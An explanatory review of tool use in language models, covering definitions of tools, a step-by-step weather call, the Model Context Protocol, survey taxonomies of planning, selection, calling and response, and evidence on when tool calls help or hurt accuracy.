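# How Language Models Use Tools: Planning, Selection, Calling and Response, and the Evidence That Tools Help

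## What a tool is and what happens when a model calls one

Tool use means connecting a language model to outside programs, such as search engines, calculators and code interpreters, which the model runs by generating text in an agreed format. Developers also call it "tool calling" or "function calling". With tools, a chatbot can look up today's news, and a coding assistant can run the program it has just written. Survey papers often divide the work into four stages: planning the task, selecting tools, calling them and writing the response. Every stage depends on individual tool calls.

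A language model on its own only predicts text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. To generate text, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. What the model retains from training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers used in this calculation, which stay fixed once training ends. Any other information has to come from the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once, which includes the user's question, any instructions and the model's own output so far.

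*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), an early survey, traces many failures of language models to this design. A model can only draw on facts in its context or its weights, and storing more facts in the weights takes a larger model. If a fact is in neither place, the model still produces plausible text, which researchers call hallucination. Context windows have grown a great deal since that survey, but models still have fixed weights and a finite context.

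Without tools, a model can't look up current facts. Lambert's textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling* gives the example "Who is the president today?" One web search can settle the question, but the weights can answer it only as of the date when the training data stopped. Today's date is also missing from the weights, though the prompt can supply it. In a guide to the text format of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) shows a sample prompt that gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and then a current date a year later.

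Language models can also get exact computations wrong, because they generate likely digits, which are not always correct. Lambert gives the example of printing pi to 50 digits. A model may reproduce the digits from its training data, with some risk of error, or write a short program to calculate them and have a computer run it.

A model cannot complete some tasks by generating text alone. Lambert gives the example of a request to move all the research papers in a downloads folder to another folder and rename them by date. A model can write correct instructions for this, but the files won't move unless something else carries them out. Better training can improve a model's arithmetic and move its knowledge cutoff forward, but it cannot remove this limitation.

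### Definitions of a tool

*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as a "function interface" to a computer program that "runs externally" to the language model. The model uses the program by generating the function call and its input arguments. "Function" means that the program takes an input and returns an output. The paper's smallest example is `plus_one`, which turns 1 into 2. "Externally" excludes anything the model does by generating more text for itself, such as working through a sum step by step. How the program works inside doesn't matter, so a few lines of arithmetic can be a tool, and so can a second language model that translates documents for the first.

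Wang and colleagues sort what tools do into three functions:

- **Perception** tools collect information from the environment. `get_time()` returns the current time, which no set of fixed weights can contain.
- **Action** tools change the environment. `make_post(website, post)` puts new content on a website.
- **Computation** tools work something out by program. A calculator is the plain case, and a translator belongs here too.

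Many tools fall under more than one heading. A search engine performs computation when it compares a query with many documents and picks the closest, and perception when it fetches those documents from the web. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, covers computation, perception and action. A query can take a square root, read names from a table or insert a new row, and a single query can combine all three uses by counting the rows of one table and writing the totals into another. The headings therefore describe uses of a tool better than they classify tools. They are still useful because mistakes under each have different consequences. A faulty perception call puts a wrong or useless fact into the context, where the model may recover from it, while a faulty action call has already changed something.

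Mialon and colleagues define a tool as an external module, "typically called using a rule or a special token", whose output goes into the model's context. They reserve "act" for calling a tool that affects the virtual or physical world and observing the result, as when a model steers a robotic arm, though they say they also use "action" loosely for any tool call. Wang and colleagues describe their own definition as somewhat broader. It is broader in that the output need not return to the context, but narrower in that the model must generate the call, whereas Mialon's definition also allows a fixed rule to trigger the tool.

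The difference matters for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Many such systems search before every answer, whatever the question. Under Mialon's definition the search component is a tool, but under a strict reading of Wang's it is not, because the model never generates a call. Wang and colleagues nonetheless say that such systems can be seen as using a retriever tool. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence. If answers improve when a system searches every time, the added text helped, but the experiment doesn't test whether the model can recognise when a search is necessary.

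Qu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Tool Learning with Large Language Models*, define tools more broadly still, counting any method that improves a language model through external means. They also treat each API as one tool. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests through which one program can use another. A weather company's API, for instance, accepts a place name and returns a forecast. Other researchers treat a tool as a bundle of several APIs, so tool counts from different papers may not be comparable. ToolBench, a large dataset for training and testing tool use, covers more than 16,000 APIs, which count as more than 16,000 tools by the first convention and fewer by the second.

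Qu and colleagues wrongly credit Mialon's survey with a sentence that defines a tool in terms of using one object in the environment, either loose or attached but movable, to change another. Mialon's definition is the one above, about modules and contexts. Wang and colleagues quote the same sentence but trace it to Shumaker and colleagues (2011), who were defining tool use by animals. The full definition, which *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory* (Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues, 2021), a paper on animal cognition, quotes from the book *Animal Tool Behavior*, also requires the user to hold the tool and manipulate it directly, which a model cannot do with a weather service. Qu's quotation ends at the same word as Wang's, so a mixed-up citation seems more likely than a misreading of Mialon. The error remains in the journal version that Qu and colleagues published in 2025.

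### One weather call, step by step

Anthropic's developer guide *Tool use with Claude* works through a full example in which a user asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco.

The developer of the assistant first writes a schema, a machine-readable description of the tool with its name, its purpose, its arguments, their types and which of them are required. In slightly shortened form:

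```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather in one place",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "description": "Town and state",
        "type": "string"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The assistant's software sends this schema to the model along with the user's question. The code that looks up the weather stays with the developer. According to OpenAI's guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's servers insert the schema into the system message, the block of instructions at the start of the prompt, in a syntax OpenAI has trained the model on. A tool description therefore takes up room in the context window like any other text, and the developer pays for it by the token. Claude Opus 5.5 also needs 286 tokens of general instructions on tool use before the first schema.

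Next the model does what it always does and predicts the following tokens. After a question about the weather and a description of a weather tool, the likely continuation is a structured request:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA"}}
```

This text is the tool call. It can name a real tool and still contain a wrong argument. Up to this point, the model has only generated text.

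Generation pauses next, as OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss shows. In OpenAI's sample, the model first generates a short note that it needs the weather function. It then generates a message addressed to that function, with the location as its content, and closes it with a marker reserved for tool calls. When the marker appears, the software running the model stops generation. This ends the run, so the model is not waiting for the result, and it generates nothing more unless the software starts another run.

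Software outside the model then reads the tool's name and arguments, runs the lookup and gets a result, which in Anthropic's example is 15 degrees Celsius and partly cloudy. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application runs the developer's own tools. Anthropic's servers run some standard tools, such as web search, and the developer sees only what ran and what it returned.

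The application then sends a second request containing the original question, the model's call and the result, with an identifier that links the result to the call. For gpt-oss, the developer also passes back the model's short note so that the text continues from where it stopped. The model processes all of this from the beginning. Since the temperature is now in its context, the likely continuation is a sentence reporting it. The model replies that it is 15 degrees and partly cloudy.

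The model would report a tool's results whether or not they were true. The weather in Anthropic's sample code is a fixed phrase that the programmer typed in, next to a comment telling developers to put a real lookup there. Nothing in the mechanism checks a result, so unless the model has some other reason to doubt it, the answer can be no better than the program behind the tool.

A model often needs more than one call. If its new text contains another call, the application runs that too and sends back the longer transcript, repeating until the model produces a plain answer. Lambert writes this loop in fewer than a dozen lines of code. In an earlier pattern, which Wang and colleagues describe from the 2023 system Toolformer, the result replaces the call. The model writes "It is" and then generates `check_weather()`, the server returns "sunny", and the sentence becomes "It is sunny". Present-day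 formats keep both the call and the result in the transcript, so later calls can build on them.

### Prompting and training

Developers can get a model to produce calls like this by prompting or training it. In prompting, the developer describes the tools in the model's input, with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting), and leaves the weights unchanged. Training changes the weights, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, in this case records in which calls are well formed and lead to correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Surveys call prompting methods tuning-free and training methods tuning-based.

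In Lambert's account, fine-tuning teaches the model the basic format and which tool to choose. Reinforcement learning suits long tasks, where the model gets one score at the end of a whole trajectory (the full record of calls, results and final answer). Training examples may come from human annotators, but annotators are expensive, and most current datasets are synthetic, meaning that a model generated them. Developers usually leave the tool's output out of the training target, so the model learns to generate the call and use the result, but not to predict what a weather service, for example, would have returned.

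In practice the two routes work together. Training teaches the general format, and the prompt supplies the particular tools, which may not have existed when training ended. A model can depend heavily on the format it learned. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss does not work correctly with any other. Anthropic reports a milder effect. It has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its own schemas for running shell commands and editing files, and it tells developers that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. It does not say how large the difference is.

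### The Model Context Protocol

The weather example connects one application to one tool. An application that needs fifty services would need fifty such connections, each with its own format, and the next application would need them all again. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaces these formats with a common one. Its November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), defines three roles. The host is the AI application, the server is a program that offers tools or data, and the client is the connector inside the host that communicates with a server.

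A client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back the available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema much like the one above. To run a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. The host puts the schemas into the prompt, the model generates a call in whatever format its developers trained it on, and the client translates that call into an MCP request, so the model doesn't handle any of these messages itself.

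The protocol's maintainers released the current version on 28 July 2026 and reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads include automated installs, so the figure measures MCP's spread among developers, not the number of tool calls. The main change is that every request now stands alone, whereas earlier versions kept a session open between client and server. A tool that needs continuity between calls, as a shopping basket would, can return an identifier, which the model includes as an argument in its next call. If a tool needs user input midway, such as confirmation before it deletes data, the server returns a request for it, and the client sends the original call again with the user's answer attached.

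## How surveys divide tool use into stages

Researchers usually work on one part of tool use at a time, such as finding the right tool, filling in its arguments or writing the final answer. In a survey published in *Frontiers of Computer Science* in 2025, Qu and colleagues sorted more than 150 papers by dividing tool use into four stages, from planning the task to writing the response. Other researchers have adopted this division. *BiasBusters* (2025), a paper on bias in how models choose tools, calls it the standard pipeline.

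Other surveys divide the subject by the parts of the system, by how the model learned to use tools, or by what the tools are for. A mistake that is easy to classify in one scheme may not fit clearly into any category of another.

### The four stages and the two modes

In the four-stage scheme, each stage works on what the previous one produced:

- **Task planning** takes the user's request and produces a set of smaller questions, in an order that respects any dependencies between them.
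- **Tool selection** takes one of these sub-questions and the available tools, and produces the tool or tools that fit.
- **Tool calling** takes the sub-question and the chosen tool's schema, and produces a call with its arguments filled in.
- **Response generation** takes the original request and the returned results, and produces the answer for the user.

Qu and colleagues then sort the methods within each stage. For planning and calling, they separate tuning-free methods (prompting) from tuning-based methods (training). For selection, they apply this split only to the model's own choice of tools. A system with too many tools to describe in one prompt first uses a retriever, a search component that shortlists the tools whose descriptions match the request. They sort retrievers by whether they match words or meanings. For response generation, they separate systems that put the tool's output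 straight into the sentence, as Toolformer did, from those that return it to the model.

They concluded that tuning gives better results but ties a model to the tools in its training data, while prompting works with any model but needs a good prompt, which can be hard to find. In *Survey of Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a review in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead classify tool use by where the model gets its knowledge of a particular tool. In intrinsic tool use, the model has learned a fixed set of tools in training and needs no description of them. In in-context tool use, the prompt describes the tools. Most commercial models now combine training with tool descriptions in the prompt, which makes them both tuning-based and in-context, so the tuning-free label describes research papers better than products.

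The four stages can run in two modes. In one-step tool use, the model plans every sub-task at the start and writes its answer from whatever the tools return, without adjusting for errors along the way. In iterative tool use, the model makes one call at a time and uses the result to choose the next. Qu and colleagues describe a move from one-step use in early systems to iterative use in later ones. Lambert's loop, which takes a few lines of code, is iterative.

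The stages are much easier to see in one-step mode. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that iterative use "is not convenient for staged demonstrations", so they choose a one-step example. In iterative mode, a model may plan, choose a tool and fill in its arguments in one short stretch of text, then repeat all three after the next result. The stages are then kinds of decision that can recur in any round, rather than successive phases of the work.

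### Five ounces of gold and a million Amazon shares

In the survey's example, a user asks GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, how much 5 ounces of gold plus 1 million Amazon shares are worth in Chinese yuan. GPT-4 gets a separate prompt for each stage.

The planning prompt instructs GPT-4 to break the request into the fewest sub-questions that cover it. GPT-4 produces three: the current dollar price of an ounce of gold, the current dollar price of an Amazon share, and the exchange rate between the dollar and the yuan. All three depend on current data, which the model's weights cannot hold. The prompt doesn't list any tools, so the plan can't take into account which ones are available.

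For selection, Qu and colleagues show only the question about gold. GPT-4 picks a metals price service over a source of news from the website Medium and a source of recent videos about cryptocurrencies. The choice is easy, but the service's description mentions only real-time exchange rates, so the only clue that it covers gold is the word "Metals" in its name.

The metals service requires two arguments: `symbols`, the currency or metal codes to look up, and `base`, the code of the base currency. GPT-4 fills in "XAU" and "USD". The survey describes this stage as extracting arguments from the question, but the question contains only "USD". The code for gold, "XAU", must have come from GPT-4's training.

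The response prompt then gives GPT-4 the returned values: 130 dollars for a share, about 1,919.76058 dollars for an ounce of gold, and 7.24 yuan to the dollar. It tells GPT-4 to answer from these results and its own knowledge. GPT-4 values the gold at 69,495.87 yuan and the shares at 941,200,000 yuan, and gives a total of 941,269,495.87. The same inputs actually give:

```
gold     5 × 1,919.76058 × 7.24   =       69,495.33
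shares   1,000,000 × 130 × 7.24   =  941,200,000.00
total                                941,269,495.33
```

The printed answer is 0.54 yuan too high. Rounding in the exchange rate can't explain the error, because the value of the shares was calculated with exactly 7.24. Qu and colleagues present the answer as a sign that GPT-4 can "perform complex calculations" and don't mention the error.

An error of half a yuan is trivial for someone with a million Amazon shares, but it shows a gap in the plan. The three sub-questions collect the inputs, but none covers the multiplication and addition, so GPT-4 did the arithmetic itself while writing the response. A fourth sub-question, sent to a calculator, would have given the exact figure. The instruction to use as few sub-questions as possible may have discouraged adding one. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its error is weak evidence about how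 well current models calculate, but any model that followed the same plan would also have had to do the arithmetic without a tool.

Someone who scored each stage separately would find sensible sub-questions, the right tool, a valid call and a wrong response. The simplest fix is to change the plan, even though the planning stage would have passed. Mialon and colleagues describe a similar problem in models without tools. A model may correctly give the dates of a celebrity's birth and death but still get the person's age wrong. Press and colleagues had already named this discrepancy the compositionality gap. Tools gave GPT-4 correct facts but did not change how it combined them.

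### Parts of the system, and an equation for one action

*Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2023), published a year before the four-stage survey, divides the system into four parts. The tool set contains the available tools. The environment is where they run, and may be real or simulated. The controller, usually a language model, decides what to do. The perceiver summarizes feedback from the user and the environment for the controller, though in a simple system it only joins the two texts.

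These parts form a loop. The controller produces an action, the environment carries it out, and the perceiver passes the outcome back to the controller, which produces the next action. Qin and colleagues write the controller's part as a probability and split it in two:

$$p(a_t \mid x_t, H_t, q) \;=\; \sum_{T_i \in \mathcal{T}} p(T_i \mid x_t, H_t, q)\; p(a_t \mid T_i, x_t, H_t, q)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $x_t$ is the latest summary of feedback, $H_t$ is the record of earlier feedback and actions, $\mathcal{T}$ is the tool set, and $a_t$ is the next action. The first factor on the right is the probability that the controller picks tool $T_i$, and the second is the probability that it then takes action $a_t$ with that tool.

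Their example is a request to book a flight to Beijing next week. The controller works out the goal, picks the airline's reservation system and enters the destination and the date. Such an action belongs to one tool, so every other term in the sum is zero. Suppose the controller picks the reservation system with probability 0.9 and, having picked it, enters the right details with probability 0.8. The action is correct only if both the tool and the details are right, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

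The equation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any controller and is not evidence that a model decides in two steps. For the tool calls in common use, however, the split matches the order of the text. In the weather example, the model generates the name `get_weather` before the location, so the tool is already fixed when it generates the arguments. The two factors correspond to Qu and colleagues' stages of selection and calling.

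This scheme adds feedback. If there are no seats to Beijing next week, the controller receives that result as part of the next $x_t$ and can look for another date. The scheme mentions writing the final answer only briefly. Lin (2024), in *Challenges and Advances in Tool Learning with Foundation Models*, keeps the same four parts and sets out four research problems: understanding what the user wants, planning, using tools and managing memory. Memory has no stage of its own in the four-stage scheme, although a long task can fill the context window with old results, and the system must then choose which to keep.

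### Where the choice of tool belongs

Zheng and colleagues divide tool use into three steps: planning, generating the instruction (their name for the tool call) and writing a reply that integrates the results. Planning begins by judging whether the request needs a tool at all, because a needless call can make the user's experience worse. It then covers how calls depend on each other. In their example, a tool that sends a message needs an argument that another tool looks up, while a tool that fetches the time depends on neither and can run at any point.

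Papers differ on which stage includes the choice of tool. Zheng and colleagues divide tool use into three steps, none of which is devoted to that choice. They treat it as part of generating the instruction when they discuss datasets, and as part of planning when they discuss evaluation. *BiasBusters* has a separate selection stage, in which a retriever shortlists tools, but its text has the model choose one of them during the calling stage.

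Some of these differences come from loose writing, but when a model names a tool and supplies its arguments in one short piece of text, the boundary between selection and calling is a matter of convention. The differences affect how to read results, because a score for "tool selection" may measure a retriever's shortlist in one paper and the model's final choice in another.

The order of the stages varies too. Qu and colleagues put planning before selection, and their gold example follows that order. Zheng and colleagues report that systems with many tools often retrieve the relevant ones before planning starts. A model that has seen the tools is less likely to plan a step that none of them can carry out. But the retriever must then work from the user's whole request, which may contain several needs, instead of from one clear sub-question.

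*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey focused on efficiency, divides tool use into three stages: tool selection, tool calling and tool-integrated reasoning. Planning is not a stage because the survey treats planning, memory and tool use as separate subjects. The third stage covers how the model uses results in further reasoning, including ways to make it call tools only when worthwhile. This stage suits iterative use better than a final "response" stage, since most results in a long task lead to another step rather than an answer.

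### Skills, training, purposes and long tasks

Mialon and colleagues' 2023 survey is organized along three axes. The first is reasoning, which they define as splitting a complex task into simpler subtasks and liken to planning. The second is using tools and acting. The third is how a system acquires these abilities, through hand-written rules or through learning. They treat reasoning and tools together because reasoning breaks the problem up and tools help to get each piece right. The survey has no category for choosing among many tools, which was a smaller problem at the time. Toolformer's dataset had five tools, by Zheng and colleagues' count.

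Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) organize their survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, by how models learn to use tools. They describe prompting, which they date mainly to 2022 and 2023, then supervised learning (fine-tuning on examples), and then reinforcement learning, which they date from 2024 onwards. They argue that many earlier surveys give a largely static picture and miss this development.

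Hu and colleagues separate learning from examples and learning from rewards, which the label "tuning-based" combines. Examples can teach a model what a good call looks like, but Hu and colleagues argue that fixed examples are often not enough to teach it to explore, recover from errors or adapt over a long task. They discuss learning when to call a tool mainly under rewards. Two of their three groups of prompting methods are close to the modes in Qu and colleagues' survey. Methods that interleave reasoning with action are iterative, and methods that decouple planning from execution are mostly one-step, though some revise the plan as results arrive. In the third group, the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it.

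The sorting has some errors. Hu and colleagues discuss AnyTool, which searches a hierarchy of tools, and EasyTool, which shortens tool descriptions, under supervised learning, but Qu and colleagues class both as tuning-free, and Zheng and colleagues list both as prompting methods.

Wang and colleagues sort tools by what people use them for: access to knowledge, computation, interaction with the world, work with images and sound, and access to specialised language models. This scheme is the most useful one for judging whether a tool would help with a type of task. They argue that for translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis, the tool would usually be another neural network, often a weaker one than the model calling it.

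Li (2025), in *A Review of Prominent Paradigms for LLM-Based Agents*, treats planning as a paradigm alongside tool use and learning from feedback, not as a stage of tool use. The review compares all three by the roles a model plays. The same model may act as a policy that chooses actions, an evaluator that judges them, or a dynamic model that predicts how the environment will change.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* that research has moved from single correct calls to agents that coordinate many tools over long tasks. Calls that are each valid can still fail together, for instance when two parallel calls change the same data. The survey covers six dimensions: planning and execution while the agent works, training, safety and control, efficiency, coping with missing tools or information, and evaluation.

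| Survey | Unit of division | What it makes visible | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mialon and colleagues | Skills, and how a system acquires them | Splitting up a problem and calling a program as separate abilities | Choosing among many tools |
| Qin and colleagues | Parts of the system | Feedback, and the environment in which tools run | The option of using no tool |
| Qu and colleagues | Four steps in handling a request | Which decision went wrong | Running the tool, and going back after an error |
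| Wang and colleagues | Purposes of tools | Which kinds of task gain from a tool | The order of decisions within one request |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three steps, beginning with whether the request needs a tool | Needless calls | The choice of tool as a decision of its own |
| Hu and colleagues | Ways of learning | What examples and rewards can each teach | Which step of a request a method improves |
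| Xu and colleagues | Problems of long tasks with many tools | Cost, safety and changes of state across calls | Mistakes inside a single call |

### Steps without a place

Most of these schemes classify methods by different criteria, so one method can have a place in several of them. ReAct, a 2022 prompting method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, appears under both planning and selection in Qu and colleagues' survey because it affects those decisions. Hu and colleagues' survey puts it under prompting because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The schemes conflict only where they use the same criterion, as the step-by-step schemes do when they place the choice of tool.

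Deciding whether a request needs a tool is the step most often missing. Qu and colleagues define planning as breaking a question down, which leaves this decision out, though they mention it elsewhere, such as when they discuss delays and how to evaluate planning. In their example, the prompt tells GPT-4 that the request requires several actions, so the model isn't given the option of answering directly. The sum in Qin and colleagues' equation runs over the available tools and has no term for using none, though a developer could add "answer now" to the set as if it were a tool. In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the model can either call a tool or finish with an answer at every step, including the first. Zheng and colleagues make the decision the first part of planning, which is the simplest solution for a scheme based on steps.

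Between calling and response, software outside the model runs the tool. In the gold example, the calling stage ends with the two codes for the metals service, and the response stage begins after the prices have been returned. While the tool runs, a service can be slow, out of date or offline, and an action tool makes changes that may be hard to undo. A scheme for sorting research on models understandably leaves this step out. Qin and colleagues include it through their environment, and Wang and colleagues include it in the switch they describe from generating text to executing a tool.

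Recovery from errors is harder to assign to a stage because it can lead back to any earlier one. Qu and colleagues discuss it under calling and name three common causes of errors: arguments in the wrong format, arguments outside the range the tool accepts, and server failures. A model can often fix the first two by reading the error message and rewriting the call. If the server is down, the model needs another tool or another plan, so it returns to selection or planning. One-step tool use doesn't allow this return. If the metals service had been down, GPT-4 would have reached the response stage without a gold price, and could only have said so or made one up.

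## Task planning: whether a tool is needed, and in what steps

In the gold example, GPT-4 could not choose whether to use tools. In ordinary use, a model first has to decide whether to call a tool or answer directly. Unnecessary calls waste time and money and can spoil an answer the model would have got right, while too few calls lead to outdated facts or wrong sums. When a request needs tools, planning also includes dividing it into steps and putting them in order.

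### Testing the choice to use a tool

MetaTool, a 2023 benchmark, includes 1,040 queries that test whether a model recognises when it needs a tool, according to *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025). Another part of MetaTool, described in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), tests whether a model admits that no suitable tool is available or makes one up. The first paper also adds a newer test, MeCa. People reviewed every query in MeCa, which mixes requests that a model can handle without tools, requests for which the right tool is available, and requests for which it is missing.

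*WTU-EVAL* (Ning, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested how the option of using tools affects a model's answers. It used six datasets that call for a tool, such as a translator or a search engine, and five that don't, such as reading comprehension. Each model answered every dataset without tools and then with the option of using them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, ChatGPT scored 89% without tools and 6% with four tools described in its prompt. Worked examples, including one in which the model used no tool, raised the score to about 76%.

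A score of 6% suggests that most runs produced no usable answer, since guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. Ning and colleagues attribute much of the drop to models failing to follow the complicated tool instructions. The test therefore measured both whether models could judge the need for a tool and whether they could follow a format. Its models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers now train models on tool formats, so current models no longer show this collapse.

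MetaTool and WTU-Eval also label each question once for all models, although a sum that a small model gets wrong may be easy for a large one. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define the need for a tool separately for each model. They gave each of four small open models ten attempts at every question without tools, and counted a tool as unnecessary for a model only if all ten answers were right. This strict standard makes missed calls easier to find.

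### Calling too often and too rarely

Cheng and colleagues then offered the models a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether they called it. Depending on the model, they chose wrongly on 26.5% to 54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of 817 factual questions.

The models both made needless tool calls and missed necessary ones. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made a needless call on 38.2% of problems and missed a necessary one on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B made a needless call on 15.0% and missed a necessary one on 39.0%. On the factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed necessary calls more often than it made needless ones. A general instruction to call less often would therefore have hurt it there, though it would have helped on arithmetic.

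Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a question. The classifiers could often predict whether the model needed a tool, though less accurately on the factual questions. Most errors arose between this internal signal and the call, so the models often had the relevant information but didn't use it.

A necessary call may still not help, because the tool can return nothing useful. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs and scoring the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 1. Each model answered without web search, with a compulsory search, and with a free choice of whether to search. For each question, Wu and colleagues then took the better of the first two scores, which reflects the best choice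 possible in hindsight. The percentages give the share of questions on which the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

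GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and gained nothing from it. It searched nearly as often as the ideal, but on the wrong questions. The hindsight column somewhat overstates the possible gain, because the higher of two scores partly reflects luck. This especially affects GPT-5.5, whose answers vary from run to run at the setting Wu and colleagues had to use. The room for improvement is probably smaller than nine points.

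Search can also make a good answer worse. Of the 150 entities that GPT-OSS-120B already described well without searching, it described 48 worse when it was required to search.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in school-level maths. For each model, they classed a problem as easy if the model solved it at least half the time without tools, and as hard otherwise. They tested six models from leading developers, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. With tools available, the models' average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the hard ones. The models made almost as many tool calls per easy problem (0.53) as per hard problem (0.58).

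Part of this is probably a selection effect. Zeng and colleagues seem to have sorted the problems by the same scores they used as the baseline, so problems that a model solved by luck ended up in the easy group and would tend to score lower on a second attempt, even without tools. This is unlikely to explain a 30-point rise on the hard problems, but it weakens the evidence that tools lowered scores on the easy ones.

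Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, compiled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. With a search tool, the average accuracy of nine models on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The number of tokens used per correct response doubled.

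Xie and colleagues suggest that this happens because documents mostly record what people know, so a search for something unknowable still returns plausible text. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that the question had no answer. When every retrieved document did, the six models compared declined to answer about 90% of the time or more. Prompts that told models to consider declining, or showed them examples, raised the rate of correct refusals by 10 to 13 points but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 2 points.

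Long research tasks give a model many more chances to make unnecessary calls. *AdaVDR* (2026) studied agents that answer questions about videos by searching. On one test set, 45.4% of an agent's calls were redundant, meaning that the model could recover the same information without them. Training that gave more weight to necessary calls cut this share to 23.8%.

### A plan as a graph

Suppose that a request does need tools. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, use the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" With a search engine as the tool, a plan needs three searches and a comparison:

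```
1 employees of Google ----------------------------+

+--> 4 compare
2 parent of Instagram --> 3 employees of parent --+
```

Each number is a sub-task, and each arrow is a dependency, where the later step needs the earlier step's result. Step 3 can't start until step 2 returns a name, because its query includes that name. Steps 1 and 2 don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time. The arrows never form a loop, because its steps would all be waiting for one another. This structure is called a directed acyclic graph.

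Otani and colleagues describe the shape of such a graph with two numbers. Depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Here that chain is steps 2, 3 and 4, so the depth is 3. Breadth is the total number of steps divided by the depth, here 4/3. If every step takes one second, the plan takes four seconds in sequence, or three if steps 1 and 2 run in parallel. A pure chain has a breadth of 1, and trying to run its steps in parallel saves no time.

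### Three ways to work through the plan

**Planning everything first.** In ReWOO, which Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, introduced, a planner writes the whole plan in one run of the model. Where a step needs a result that doesn't exist yet, the planner puts in a placeholder:

```
#E1 = Search[number of employees of Google]
#E2 = Search[parent company of Instagram]
#E3 = Search[number of employees of #E2]
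```

Ordinary software then runs the searches and replaces `#E2` with the name it finds. A second run of the model, the solver, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer, including the comparison. This takes two model runs, however many searches the plan contains. If the search for Instagram's parent fails, step 3 goes ahead with an error message or an empty space in its query. The solver is instructed to treat the evidence with caution, so it may fill the gap from its own knowledge, but it can't request another search.

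HuggingGPT, another system from 2023, also plans first. Hu and colleagues describe it as a language model acting as controller over many specialised models, which serve as its tools. The controller lists the sub-tasks and their dependencies, chooses a model for each sub-task, and writes a response once it has the results. The three look-ups here would take five runs of the controller, one for the plan, three for the choices and one for the response. The basic procedure has no step for revising the plan after a failure.

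In ReAct, the model writes a short thought ("I need Google's headcount"), then an action, which is one tool call. The software runs the call and adds the result to the text as an observation, and the model continues from there. Three searches and an answer take four model runs. If the second search fails, the error appears in the text and the model can rephrase the query, which adds one run, but nothing prevents it from repeating the same failed call.

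**Searching over alternatives.** DFSDT (depth-first search decision tree) comes from ToolLLM, the project behind the ToolBench dataset. It starts like ReAct, but the model can also give up on a path. The software then goes back to an earlier point in the transcript and asks for a different next step, showing the model what it has already tried. DFSDT ends when one path reaches an answer. If every step succeeds, the question takes four runs, as in ReAct. If the second search fails and the model gives up on that path, it takes six: the Google search, the failed search, the decision to give up, a new search for the parent company, the search for its headcount, and the answer.

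Backtracking restores an earlier transcript but doesn't undo the effects of tool calls. If the model sent an email or booked a flight on the abandoned path, that action still stands, so backtracking is safest with tools that only look things up or calculate. In their survey of long tasks, Xu and colleagues mention ARTIS, a system that tries out high-risk actions in an internal simulator before committing to one.

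| Procedure | Model runs if every search works | Model runs if the search for Instagram's parent fails once |
|---|---|---|
| ReWOO | 2 | 2, with evidence missing |
| HuggingGPT | 5 | 5, with evidence missing |
| ReAct | 4 | 5 |
| DFSDT | 4 | 5 if the model retries at once, 6 if it backtracks |

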